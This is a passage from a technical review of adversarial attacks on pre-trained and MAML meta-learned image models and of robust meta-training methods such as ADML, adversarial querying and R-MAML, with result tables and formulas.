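An attacker doesn't always know the victim's classes. Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, tested an attack that doesn't need this knowledge on VGG Face, a public face-recognition network. They froze its feature extractor and trained a new head to recognise between 5 and 20 people. The attacker knew only the extractor, and made pictures that drove one of its 4,096 features to a very high value while keeping the others at zero or below. If the head gives that feature a larger weight for one person than for anyone else, it confidently identifies the picture as that person.

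With five people, the model made an identification with over 99% confidence for 87.82% of these pictures, compared with 12.60% of photographs of strangers. When the model also had a class for unknown faces, the attack still succeeded in 78.24% of cases, while the strangers' photographs never did. Fine-tuning more of the network's layers made the attack less effective, as we would expect if it relied on shared features.

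Unlike a transferred perturbation, this attack doesn't have to keep the picture close to an original, and the attacker could even start from a blank image. The target value for the chosen feature was 1,000, while the largest value Rezaei and Liu observed for normal faces was 47.22. When they lowered the target to 50, the attack almost never worked. The experiment mainly shows that a head trained on normal faces can make confident predictions from very abnormal features.

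Abdelkader and colleagues froze a residual network trained on ImageNet and gave it a new head for CIFAR-10, which reached 77.90% accuracy. The attacker knew nothing about the new task and used the old ImageNet head to push each picture towards a different ImageNet class, with perturbations limited to 8/255. This lowered the CIFAR-10 accuracy to 33.81%. Gaussian noise of the same size lowered it to 55.62%, so about half the drop came from the choice of perturbation rather than its size. MAML's starting weights have no equivalent of the ImageNet head, with its fixed and meaningful classes, so this version of the attack wouldn't carry over directly.

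Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, studied victims whose owners had fine-tuned the network on ten different datasets. They noticed that fine-tuning changes the early layers least, and therefore looked for one fixed pattern δ that makes the first layer respond as strongly as possible to many ImageNet pictures:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\|z_1(x+\delta)\|^2\right].$$

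Here $z_1$ is the first layer's output. The full version of the attack also uses random noise images, so the pattern depends less on ImageNet. The budget was 5% of the brightness range, or about 13/255. The table gives the average share of test pictures that the fine-tuned models misclassified, including those they would have misclassified without the attack.

| Pre-trained network | Every pixel value raised by 5% | Pattern made to change the parent's answers | Pattern made to disturb early layers |
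|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 12.97% | 59.34% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 13.76% | 69.28% | 77.80% |
| Vision transformer | 12.52% | 66.95% | 95.30% |

A pattern that causes fewer errors in the parent can cause more in the fine-tuned models. On ResNet101, the pattern aimed at the parent's answers caused errors on 94.62% of ImageNet pictures. A simpler version of the early-layer attack caused errors on only 37.44%, but it did more damage after fine-tuning, with an average error of about 67%. An evaluator who tested both patterns only on the public parent model would have dismissed the one that was more harmful to the fine-tuned models.

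Ban and Dong explain this by gradient alignment, the similarity of the attack's gradients from one picture to the next. On ResNet101, it was 0.61 for the simple early-layer attack and close to zero for the attack on the parent's answers. A pattern that depends less on particular pictures should transfer better to new datasets. But on the vision transformer, another feature attack had almost the same alignment as theirs (0.128 against 0.139) and caused errors 53% of the time, compared with 94% for theirs, so alignment alone can't explain the results.

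These figures come from single runs, and averages hide large differences. The full early-layer attack on ResNet101 caused errors on 94.24% of car pictures but only 14.60% of CIFAR-10 pictures. The controls also vary the perturbation but not the victim model's origin. First layers in most image networks detect edges and textures, so a pattern that overwhelms one network's first layer might overwhelm an unrelated network's too. The universal perturbations in Zhang, Sang and colleagues' ImageNet comparison hardly affected models trained from scratch, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because that attack was different.

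Longer fine-tuning doesn't necessarily protect the victim model either. After five passes through the training data of STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, a model had 55.02% accuracy under Ban and Dong's attack. After 19 passes it had 28.96%, although its accuracy on unaltered images had risen by 1.63 points. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) also reports that its attack still worked after full fine-tuning on four datasets.

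Later attacks search more directly for weaknesses that fine-tuning leaves in place. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) uses a public vision transformer to make a separate perturbation for each picture, and targets models that classify pictures, detect objects or outline them. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (2024) uses meta-learning to find a starting perturbation from which a few further steps should produce a strong attack on any model fine-tuned from Segment Anything, a public network for outlining objects. Because this method learns a starting point for perturbing pictures rather than for training a model, it provides no evidence about MAML's starting weights.

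### Shared encoders in vision-language models

Large vision-language models answer questions about pictures. An image encoder turns the picture into features, and a small layer converts these into input for a language model, which writes the answer. Several such models use CLIP, a public encoder trained to match pictures with captions. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacked CLIP alone, without access to the language model or the question.

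The attack used 100 steps of PGD to alter the picture so that its features pointed in a direction as different as possible from the original's. It maximised the difference in direction rather than the distance because a long shift may lie mostly along features that the next layer ignores. With budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, the attack reduced captioning performance by up to 94.5% and question-answering performance by up to 75.7%.

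The effect of an attack also depends on which features it targets. CLIP produces one summary vector for the whole picture and a separate vector for each small patch, and these language models usually read the patch vectors. Under the paper's assumptions, an attack on the summary vector changes what reaches the language model by at most about a fifth as much as an equally large attack on the patch vectors. For MAML, the corresponding target would be the last feature layer, which feeds the head. Ban and Dong had to target early layers because ordinary fine-tuning changes the later ones most, but adaptation in MAML barely changes any of the feature layers.

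Mei and colleagues also found that attacks made for one task, with full access to the model, did little harm on another. An image altered to spoil the caption hardly affected the model's answers to questions, and vice versa, whereas the attack on the encoder worked for both tasks. The model had the same weights in both tasks, so identical weights don't guarantee that an attack aimed at one kind of answer will spoil another. This is a good reason to expect feature-level attacks to transfer better than attacks on a specific kind of answer between MAML models with different tasks.

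For models with a linear connecting layer W, they prove that

$$\|W \Delta z\| \ge \sigma_{\min}(W)\, \|\Delta z\|.$$

The number $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest factor by which the layer can scale a shift. If it is above zero, the layer can't cancel the attack, although the language model might still answer correctly. This guarantee doesn't extend to a few-shot classifier whose head turns 800 features into five scores, because the head reduces shifts in at least 795 independent directions to zero.

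Transfer didn't depend entirely on sharing an encoder. Perturbations made with CLIP also harmed Qwen-VL, which Mei and colleagues treat as having a different encoder. Perturbations made with more robust encoders transferred even better. This may be because, as the linear example suggests, models with fewer fragile features available are more likely to rely on the same stable ones.

Work from 2026 assumes that such attacks succeed and sets harder goals. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the fine-tuned model gives the particular answer the attacker wanted. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) is meant for owners who can't control pre-training. It aims to tune the public encoder once so that it resists these perturbations on many tasks without losing clean accuracy. *Smart App Attack* (2022)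 cites similar earlier attacks for text, which used a pre-trained model's features to fool fine-tuned models.

### The missing test on MAML

The closest evidence from few-shot methods comes from attacks on support sets. Oldewage and colleagues used a model that scales and shifts its features for each task to alter half the support images by up to 30% of the brightness range. They then gave the altered support set to two other models, one with the same underlying feature extractor but no scaling, and one with a separately trained extractor. The accuracies on CIFAR-100 tasks were as follows.

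| Model that learns from the support set | Clean support set | Altered support set |
|---|---|---|
| The model used for the attack | 54.5% | 3.6% |
| Same extractor, scaling switched off | 50.5% | 32.7% |
| Separate extractor, no scaling | 40.1% | 28.9% |

Sharing the extractor wasn't enough to preserve most of the attack. The model that shared it lost 35% of its accuracy and the other lost 28%, a small difference given margins of error of two to three points. The gap was clearer on ImageNet tasks with a budget of 10%, where the losses were 20% and 9%. But this kind of attack exploits how a particular model learns from its support set, so it may transfer badly for reasons that wouldn't affect attacks that alter test pictures.

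An attack on one class can also work in other tasks. *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* reports a very high success rate when the attacker reused the same altered pictures of a class in new tasks where the other classes were different. The rate was lower when the attacker added the same perturbations to new pictures of that class.

None of this replaces a test on MAML, because ordinary pre-training differs from it in several ways:

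- **Amount of data.** ImageNet networks learn from over a million pictures and are much larger than the usual MAML network. An attack on their general-purpose features may disturb something that almost every task needs. A small extractor trained on 64 classes may have less general features, and it isn't obvious whether attacks on them would transfer better or worse.
- **Length of fine-tuning.** Most of the victims above trained for many passes through a dataset, compared with about ten steps in MAML. Shorter fine-tuning should keep the features closer to the parent's and help transfer, although the STL10 result shows that longer fine-tuning can help the attacker too.
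- **A new head.** Owners of ordinary pre-trained networks usually attach a new head, while MAML also supplies the head's starting weights. This could make siblings more alike, but the arbitrary order of the classes works against it.

The missing experiment would take fairly little compute. A researcher could fine-tune victim models from one set of MAML weights, then attack their test images with feature-level perturbations computed from those same weights, from a second MAML run with a different seed, and from ordinary supervised weights, with random noise as a further control. If the weakness is inherited in the stricter sense, perturbations from the victims' own starting weights should do the most damage. If those from the second run do as much damage, the common training data or architecture would explain the weakness better than the shared weights.

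## How can MAML be trained so that the fine-tuned models resist attack?

A trainer who wants robust models can attack a task's support pictures, its query pictures or both. The choice also affects people who later fine-tune the weights. Most of them use clean pictures, and ideally that would be enough to produce a robust model.

### Crossing clean and attacked pictures

Yin, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Meta-Learning*, made the first attempt. Their method, ADML, fine-tunes two copies of the network on every training task. One copy learns from clean support pictures and the other from attacked ones. The trainer then tests each copy on the opposite kind of query picture. Write S and Q for a task's clean support and query sets, and S* and Q* for the attacked versions. With one inner step, the two objectives are

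$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_{Q_i}\!\left(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_{S_i^*}(\theta)\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \min_\theta \sum_i L_{Q_i^*}\!\left(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_{S_i}(\theta)\right).$$

MAML can be trained with two outer objectives. The first is low when fine-tuning on attacked pictures produces a model that does well on clean ones. The second is low when fine-tuning on clean pictures produces a model that does well on attacked ones. The trainer takes an outer step on the first objective, then one on the second.

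Yin and colleagues also tried the obvious alternative, MAML-AD, which mixes clean and attacked pictures in both sets. They used FGSM for all attacks in training and testing. These are the accuracies on 5-shot miniImageNet at the larger of their two attack budgets.

| Training | Clean support, clean query | Clean support, attacked query | Attacked support, clean query | Attacked support, attacked query |
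|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 61.45% | 36.65% | 41.49% | 45.46% |
| MAML-AD | 57.13% | 41.65% | 43.21% | 52.07% |
| ADML | 59.38% | 57.03% | 58.06% | 55.27% |

ADML loses only about two points when the attacker alters the query pictures, while MAML-AD loses more than 15. After fine-tuning on attacked pictures, however, MAML-AD does nearly nine points better on attacked queries than on clean ones, even though a successful attack should make it do worse. Perhaps the model learned to recognise a pattern that FGSM leaves in the pictures of each class, which helps only when the support and query sets both contain it. ADML would prevent this, because the pattern is never in both sets for either copy of the model.

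The size of ADML's lead is less certain. FGSM is a weak attack, and it seems to have been unusually weak here, since even ordinary MAML kept 36.65% accuracy. *Rethinking the Number of Shots in Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Duan, Kang and colleagues, 2022) reports 7.36% for a similar MAML network under FGSM. Goldblum and colleagues retested ADML with a stronger attack and found it much less robust than its FGSM results suggest.

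### Attacking only the query pictures

Adversarial querying, the method of Goldblum and colleagues, keeps only the second of ADML's objectives. Write A(θ, S) for the weights that result from fine-tuning θ on the support set S. The trainer then solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{S,(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(A(\theta,S),\, x+\delta,\, y\big)\right].$$

This is the min-max problem of ordinary adversarial training with one change. The attacker faces the fine-tuned weights A(θ, S) instead of the weights θ that the trainer is adjusting. Training repeats four steps:

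1. Draw several tasks, each with a support set and a query set.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on each clean support set.
3. Run PGD on each query set, using the gradients of the copy that has just learned that task.
4. Update θ to lower the loss on the attacked query pictures, differentiating through the fine-tuning as MAML does.

For one inner step, the meta-gradient is

$$\left(I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_S(\theta)\right) \nabla L_{Q^*}(\theta').$$

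The matrix is the same as in ordinary MAML because fine-tuning still uses clean pictures, and only the gradient on the right changes. When computing this gradient, the trainer treats the altered pictures as fixed, although PGD would have produced slightly different ones for a different θ. If PGD found the exact maximum, this would not affect the gradient, because a small change in the perturbation would change the loss by almost nothing. PGD only gets close to the maximum, so the gradient is approximate.

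A can stand for any differentiable fine-tuning procedure, so Goldblum and colleagues could apply the method to prototypical networks, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet as well as MAML.

### One formula for both loops

Wang and colleagues put the choices into a single formula, which they call robustness-regularised MAML, or R-MAML. Let R be the attacked loss, that is, the average of the highest loss that an attacker can cause on each picture within the budget. For each task, the fine-tuned weights θ' come from lowering

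$$L_S + \gamma_{\text{in}} R_S,$$

and the outer loop changes the starting weights to lower the average over tasks of

$$L_Q(\theta') + \gamma_{\text{out}} R_Q(\theta').$$

γ_in sets the weight of the attacked support images in fine-tuning, and γ_out sets the weight of the attacked query images in the outer loop. If both are zero, the training is ordinary MAML.

Adversarial querying is the case γ_in = 0 and γ_out = ∞. To see why, divide the outer objective by 1 + γ_out, which doesn't change where its minimum lies:

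$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma_{\text{out}}}\, L_Q(\theta') + \frac{\gamma_{\text{out}}}{1+\gamma_{\text{out}}}\, R_Q(\theta').$$

As γ_out grows, the weight on the clean loss goes to 0 and the weight on the attacked loss goes to 1. Wang and colleagues usually set γ_out to 0.2, so the clean loss has a weight of 5/6 and the attacked loss 1/6. R-MAML_out is their name for the version with γ_in = 0, and R-MAML_both is the version that attacks both sets.

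MAML-AD is roughly the case where both numbers are 1 and the attacks are generated with FGSM. ADML doesn't fit the formula because it produces two fine-tuned models per task instead of one, and tests them on different images.

### Why clean fine-tuning can end in a robust model

A model can learn from clean pictures alone and still resist attack, because the trainer measures the loss on attacked query pictures after the clean fine-tuning has finished. If clean fine-tuning makes the model fragile, this loss is high, and the outer update changes the starting weights so that the same fine-tuning does less harm next time. Over many tasks, this produces starting weights from which clean fine-tuning leads to a robust model.

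We can illustrate this with numbers in the earlier toy example of outlines and striping. Each measurement is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. An attacker can change the outline measurement by 0.2 and the striping measurement by 3. Suppose the feature extractor multiplies the striping measurement by a factor s, which the outer loop can adjust, and the head starts with zero weights.

Fine-tuning takes one step on a clean picture from each class. The update to each head weight is proportional to the value of its feature, so with a suitable learning rate the new head weights are 1 for the outline and s for the striping. A clean query picture of the first class then scores 1 + s². An attacker can lower the picture's outline measurement to 0.8 and its striping measurement to −2, which reduces the score to 0.8 − 2s². The model classifies the picture correctly if the score is positive.

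| Striping factor s | Clean score | Attacked score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

Ordinary MAML raises s, because a higher clean score means a lower clean loss. Adversarial querying lowers s to zero, because the attacked score is highest when s is zero. Both methods use the same support pictures and fine-tuning step.

The outer loop can't get the same result by adjusting the head's initial weights. A negative initial weight on the striping would cancel the update in one task, but the order of the classes is arbitrary, and in a task with the two classes swapped the same weight would double the dependence on striping. The change therefore has to happen in the feature extractor, which every later task shares.

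R-MAML ends up in between. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), and γ_out = 0.2, the best value of s is about 0.63, where the attacked score is just above zero. The model then relies on the fragile feature as much as is possible without giving the wrong answer under attack. If the attacker's budget were slightly larger than in training, this model would fail before the one from adversarial querying.

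The argument applies only to the kind of fine-tuning that the outer loop tests. Starting weights that stay robust through ten small steps on 25 pictures may not stay robust through thousands of steps on a large dataset. With enough fine-tuning, an owner's network could learn to measure striping again.

### What happens when the trainer also attacks the support set

Attacking the support pictures as well as the query pictures doubles the number of attacks in training, and owners may have to attack their own support pictures too. The extra work might be worthwhile if it gave better results. Goldblum and colleagues compared MAML trained with attacks on the query pictures alone to MAML trained with attacks on both sets. The table gives robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

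| Task | Attacked in training | After clean fine-tuning | After adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, 5-shot | Query | 23.07% | 23.29% |
| miniImageNet, 5-shot | Query and support | 22.55% | 23.03% |
| Omniglot, 5-shot | Query | 95.85% | 96.14% |
| Omniglot, 5-shot | Query and support | 77.73% | 95.65% |
| Omniglot, 1-shot | Query | 88.72% | 89.01% |
| Omniglot, 1-shot | Query and support | 82.23% | 88.97% |

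Attacking both sets brings no benefit in any row. On miniImageNet the two methods differ by only half a point. That is larger than the test's sampling error, but two training runs of the same method could easily differ by as much. The 1-shot miniImageNet results don't help compare the methods, because clean accuracy was barely above chance for both.

On 5-shot Omniglot, attacking both the support and query sets during training lowered robust accuracy after clean fine-tuning to 77.73%, compared with 82.28% for ordinary MAML. With adversarial fine-tuning, the same model reached 95.65%. This is probably because the outer loop only evaluated models that had learned from attacked support pictures, so it selected starting weights that suit adversarial fine-tuning rather than clean fine-tuning.

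Goldblum and colleagues conclude that networks trained this way lose much of their robustness without adversarial fine-tuning. Their results support this on Omniglot but not on miniImageNet, where adversarial fine-tuning adds only half a point. The two datasets differ in many ways, and the experiments don't show which difference explains the result.

They rule out attacking only the support set by arguing that the outer loop would then measure accuracy on clean query pictures, so nothing in the objective would reward resistance to attacked test pictures. But it would reward resistance to poisoned support sets, because the model would have to do well on clean pictures after learning from attacked ones. The first half of ADML trains for this, and in Yin and colleagues' table ADML reaches 58.06% on clean queries after fine-tuning on attacked pictures, against 41.49% for ordinary MAML. However,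 those pictures were ordinary FGSM examples, and the support-set attacks that Xu and colleagues designed are stronger because they follow the gradient through fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison at smaller budgets, on 1-shot miniImageNet. They trained R-MAML_out and R-MAML_both with ten steps of PGD at 2/255. After fine-tuning on 2,400 new tasks, the two had nearly the same robust accuracy at every attack budget tested, up to 10/255. Adversarial fine-tuning added only 0.6 points to the robust accuracy of R-MAML_out and lowered its clean accuracy from 40.9% to 39.6%.

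In a third comparison, Duan and colleagues trained all three methods themselves and tested them with ten steps of PGD at 2/255. On 1-shot miniImageNet, robust accuracy was 27.15% for ADML, 28.08% for adversarial querying and 27.87% for R-MAML. With a larger network, ResNet-12, the figures were 31.30%, 32.40% and 31.14%. All three methods attack the query pictures after clean fine-tuning, and what else they do with the support set seems to matter little.

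MAML-AD is the exception, because it also attacks query pictures but Yin and colleagues found it far less robust than ADML. R-MAML_both, which has a very similar objective, did well. The most likely reason is that the two methods use different attacks. If FGSM leaves a recognisable pattern, including FGSM pictures in both the support and query sets teaches the model to use that pattern. Ten steps of PGD against each new model would leave a less regular pattern. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

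The results also fit Raghu and colleagues' finding that ordinary MAML's features hardly change during fine-tuning. If the same is true of robust MAML, a few clean steps can't destroy its robust features and a few adversarial steps can't add much to them. The agreement between the three comparisons may therefore depend on short fine-tuning with small steps. A method such as BOIL, which makes the features change in the inner loop, would be a much harder test.

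### What single neurons can show

Wang and colleagues altered pictures to activate a single unit in the network. The alterations formed recognisable objects after R-MAML training but not after ordinary MAML. The researchers took this as a sign of robustness because previous work had found that units in robust networks respond to patterns people recognise.

The altered pictures looked much the same for R-MAML_out and R-MAML_both, which suggests that attacking the support set as well doesn't produce a different kind of feature. They also looked much the same before and after clean fine-tuning, as we would expect if the starting weights already contain the robust features and fine-tuning leaves them in place.

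Pictures like these can make the explanation more plausible, but they can't measure how much robustness survives. Readers have to judge by eye whether two patterns are alike, and one unit may not be typical of the hundreds in its layer. The features could also stay recognisable while the head comes to rely on the more fragile ones. Robust accuracy after clean fine-tuning is better evidence because it tests the claim directly.

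### Cheaper attacks and other losses

The attack is usually the slowest part of robust training, since every PGD step needs its own pass through the network. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a one-step attack, which starts from a random perturbation within the budget and follows the gradient once. A network trained this way might learn to resist only one-step attacks. But against ten-step PGD, the model reached 23.04% robust accuracy, compared with 22.9% after training with the slower attack. Clean accuracy differed by at most a tenth of a point. Wang and colleagues used the one-step attack for most of their later experiments.

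Fine-tuning only the head in the inner loop, as ANIL does, also saves time. Robust accuracy stayed at 22.7%, but clean accuracy fell to 37.46%.

The next change replaces the attacked loss with TRADES, a loss that compares the model's answers with each other instead of with the true label. Let p_k(x) be the probability that the model gives class k for picture x. The attacker looks for the perturbation that makes

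$$-\sum_k p_k(x)\,\log p_k(x+\delta)$$

as large as possible, and the trainer then lowers it. The sum is small when the model is confident about the clean picture and gives the same answer for the altered one.

If training used only this loss, a model could bring it close to zero by confidently giving every picture the same label, because its answer would never change. The clean loss prevents this because it requires the right labels. TRADES therefore needs a finite γ_out, whereas adversarial querying sets it to infinity. Wang and colleagues used γ_out = 5 with TRADES.

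Goldblum and colleagues tested TRADES with R2-D2 on 5-shot miniImageNet, where adversarial querying gives 31.52% robust accuracy. With a weight of 3 on the TRADES term, robust accuracy rose to 32.30% and clean accuracy fell from 57.87% to 51.51%. With a weight of 6, robust accuracy fell to 22.04% and clean accuracy to 34.29%. The model may have started to approach the useless solution at that weight, although the same weight did much less damage on CIFAR-FS. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, TRADES alone made little difference, raising robust accuracy to 23.56%.

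Its main advantage is that it doesn't need labels, so the trainer can add unlabelled pictures to the training data. Wang and colleagues added as many extra pictures from ImageNet as miniImageNet contains, and robust accuracy rose to 25.51%. For CIFAR-FS, they added 500 unlabelled pictures per training class from STL10. They found no suitable unlabelled drawings for Omniglot, and people with other unusual data, such as recordings of neural tissue, could have the same problem.

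The last addition is contrastive learning, which teaches a network that different versions of a picture belong together. The trainer crops, rotates or otherwise changes a picture to make a second version. Let z be the features of the picture, z⁺ those of its second version and z⁻ those of other pictures. The contrastive loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{z\cdot z^{+}/\tau}}{e^{z\cdot z^{+}/\tau} + \sum e^{z\cdot z^{-}/\tau}},$$

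where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar features. The loss is low when the two versions have similar features and other pictures have different ones. Wang and colleagues also used the attacked copy of each picture as one of its versions, so the loss pulls its features back towards those of the original.

Limiting how far an attack can move a model's features should help on new tasks as well as on the training tasks. In Nern and colleagues' bound, the rise in loss under attack depends on this movement, whatever head is placed on top of the features. Contrastive learning reduces the movement without using the labels of any particular task. Together with TRADES, it raised robust accuracy to 26.81%, the highest in Wang and colleagues' comparison, against 24.9% for adversarial querying. With ResNet18 the gain was smaller, from 19.94% for plain R-MAML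 to 21.47%.

### Training with more pictures than the owner will have

MAML training usually uses the same number of support images as will be available for fine-tuning. Duan and colleagues found that robust training works better with more support images than that. Their method, ITS-MAML, is R-MAML_out with this larger support set and equal weights on the losses for clean and attacked query images.

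The idea came from counting how many independent directions are needed to account for 90% of the variation in the features of clean pictures. For networks trained with one support picture per class, the count was 80 for ordinary MAML and only 22 for robust MAML. The robust network's features vary in fewer ways, which could explain why it misclassifies more pictures. When robust MAML was trained with six support pictures per class, its count rose to 86, slightly above the count for ordinary MAML trained with one.

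Accuracy followed the same pattern. On 1-shot test tasks, a network trained with six images per class reached 43.82% clean accuracy, compared with 37.16% for R-MAML and 45.00% for ordinary MAML. The six-image network's robust accuracy was 26.71%, about one percentage point below R-MAML's.

This doesn't show that having more directions improves accuracy, because a larger support set changes many things about training, including how noisy the inner-loop gradients are, and any of them might raise both. But the method needs nothing more from the owner, since fine-tuning still uses one clean picture per class.

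### Treating each attack as a task

In all the methods so far, a new task means new classes. Some researchers keep the classes fixed and make each *attack* a task, so that the starting weights can adapt quickly to attacks not seen in training.

Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, did this for radio receivers. Their network identifies which of seven methods the sender used to encode data in a received signal. An attacker can cause errors by transmitting carefully chosen interference. Attackers can't normally see the receiver's network, so they generate the interference using a substitute network they have trained.

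A training task therefore consists of an attack method and a substitute. The trainer repeats these steps:

1. Pick one of five attack methods and one of eleven substitute networks, and train the substitute on clean signals.
2. Use the attack on the substitute to compute perturbations, and add them to the signals.
3. Split the altered signals into a support set and a query set.
4. Fine-tune on the support set, then update the starting weights from the query loss.

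Both loops use attacked signals here, and the outer loop selects weights that can learn to cope with a new attack from a few examples of it. Training used 50 of the 55 possible pairs of attack and substitute, and testing used the other five. The test signals came from a different and more difficult dataset. The table gives the error rates under attack. Random guessing among the seven classes would give an error rate of 85.7%.

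| Training before deployment | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on 10 signals per class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Clean signals | 79.6% | 63.8% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 66.0% | 58.0% |
| Attacks as tasks | 53.6% | 45.2% |

Another method, which also uses unlabelled signals from the new dataset, had an error of 39.1% after training with attacks as tasks, compared with 52.0% after ordinary adversarial training.

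Owfi and colleagues describe the test attacks as completely unseen, but only the pairs were new. Each attack method belongs to eleven pairs and the test used only five, so every method must have appeared in at least six training tasks. The test also combined a new dataset with an attack, so part of the gain may come from better adaptation to new signals in general, which is what MAML is designed for.

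The results also don't show what an attacker with access to the network itself could do, because all the perturbations came from substitute networks. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR10 network was far less accurate when the attacker used the network itself instead of a copy.

*MAD* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study, has the same weakness in a stronger form. It ran 30 attacks on an ordinary network for digits and another for CIFAR10 photographs, and kept only the altered pictures that fooled these networks. Each attack then supplied training tasks for a new network, which learned to recognise the altered pictures and could adapt to a further attack from a few examples. The new network's score for defending against attacks reached 99.77% on digits and 92.98% on photographs, while clean accuracy fell by at most 0.06% and 6.24%. But the study never computed attacks against the new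 network itself. An attacker who used that network's gradients might do far better, so these scores don't measure robust accuracy as defined here.

The same idea can also be used to train a detector. *MetaAdvDet* (2019) draws a random attack for each task and trains a network to tell altered pictures from clean ones, so that the network can learn to spot a new attack from a few examples. *Meta Invariance Defense Towards Generalizable Robustness to Unknown Adversarial Attacks* (2024) instead looks for features that stay the same across attacks. It adds training losses to encourage this, arguing that meta-learning can select robust weights but doesn't by itself make the features stable.

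Tasks can also differ only in the strength of the attack. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) uses a method of this kind as a baseline for its own way of training drones to avoid each other. In this baseline, each task has its own perturbation budget, and a generator network produces the perturbations. Training alternates between the generator and the drone's controller, which is trained with first-order MAML.

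These methods show that starting weights can pass on an ability to cope with new attacks, at least when the attacks resemble those in training. In the radio experiments, though, the signals used for fine-tuning already contained the attacker's interference. Adversarial querying and R-MAML_out were designed for model owners who have only clean examples of a new task.

### How much theory supports these methods

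The argument for attacking the query set is a good reason to expect robustness, but it isn't a proof. Robust MAML involves three nested problems: fine-tuning a model, finding the worst attack on it, and updating the starting weights. Wang and colleagues did not prove that R-MAML training converges, and left this to future work. Even a convergence proof would cover only the training tasks. To guarantee robustness for an owner, a theorem would also have to bound the loss under attack on classes absent from training.

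The closest result, a theorem in *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation* (2024), bounds the loss of a meta-learned model on new tasks when an adversary chooses the tasks. The adversary starts by choosing tasks uniformly, then shifts towards those on which the model does badly. The theorem assumes a limit on how far this shift can stretch or squeeze the range of tasks, which restricts how much more common a hard task can become.

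The adversary in this theorem changes how often each task appears but does not alter the images. The theorem would cover attacked images only if we counted every possible alteration of a query set as a separate task. PGD also computes its alterations from the weights of the model under attack, so they differ from model to model. So far, only experiments support the claim that robustness trained into the starting weights survives clean fine-tuning.

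## How much resistance do these methods give, and what does it cost?

Robust training raises MAML's accuracy under attack, but some of the published figures are close to what random guessing would achieve. It also lowers accuracy on clean images and takes longer than standard training. The size of the gains depends heavily on which attack is used in the test.

### Comparing the gains with guessing

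A model that gives every picture the same label scores 20% on a 5-way task even under attack, so a robust accuracy of 23% is only three points better than learning nothing. But a model with 15% robust accuracy may still have gained some resistance from robust training if it gets half the clean pictures right, since ordinary MAML has almost no robust accuracy.

To allow for both figures, suppose the owner of an ordinary model flips a weighted coin for each picture, and with probability c gives a fixed label instead of the model's answer. If the ordinary model has clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R, in per cent, the mixture has

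$$\text{clean} = 20c + C(1-c), \qquad \text{robust} = 20c + R(1-c).$$

The owner can choose c so that the mixture matches the clean accuracy of any robust model that does worse than the ordinary one on clean pictures. Robust training is only worthwhile if the resulting model has higher robust accuracy than that mixture. The table shows this comparison for three models that Goldblum and colleagues trained with adversarial querying, which attacks only the query pictures, and tested with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

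| Model | Clean | Robust | Robust accuracy of the coin-flipping owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML, 1-shot miniImageNet | 21.42% | 17.9% | 18.9% |
| MAML, 5-shot miniImageNet | 33.45% | 23.07% | 13.3% |
| R2-D2, 5-shot CIFAR-FS | 69.25% | 44.80% | 4.3% |

The 1-shot MAML model does no better than a coin flip. It may give nearly the same answer for most pictures, as some of Mądry and colleagues' small networks did. Because the model learned so little, we can't tell from this result whether resistance survives fine-tuning on one picture per class.

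The 5-shot MAML model clearly outperforms the coin baseline, so some resistance survives when clean fine-tuning updates every layer. But it classifies only a third of clean pictures correctly, so few owners would want to use it.

R2-D2 gives much stronger evidence that a model can learn a new task from 25 clean pictures and still resist attack. But it fits only a new head, so its result is little evidence about fine-tuning every layer, as MAML does. The dataset also seems easier. With MAML and adversarial querying, Wang and colleagues measured 52.32% clean and 33.96% robust accuracy on 5-shot CIFAR-FS, also at 8/255 but with ten steps of PGD. This is better evidence for MAML than either of its miniImageNet results.

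The share of clean accuracy that these models keep under attack is a misleading way to compare them, because a model that always gave the same answer would keep 100%. The 1-shot MAML model keeps 84%, the 5-shot one 69% and R2-D2 65%, so the least useful model looks the most robust.

### How much clean accuracy the owner loses

Most of the evidence on the trade-off comes from tests at a smaller perturbation budget. Wang and colleagues report these figures for 1-shot miniImageNet, using a four-layer network and ten steps of PGD at 2/255.

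| Training | Clean | Robust | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MAML | 43.6% | 3.17% | 42 |
| Adversarial querying | 29.6% | 24.9% | 52 |
| R-MAML | 40.9% | 22.9% | 54 |
| R-MAML with one-step attacks | 40.82% | 23.04% | 44 |
| R-MAML with contrastive learning | 38.60% | 26.81% | not reported |

On clean pictures, ordinary MAML is 23.6 points more accurate than guessing. Adversarial querying loses 14 of those points, R-MAML loses 2.7 and the contrastive version loses 5. In return, their robust accuracy is between 2.9 and 6.8 points above the 20% expected from guessing. All three still easily beat guessing on clean pictures, but none would be much use to someone who expected constant attacks.

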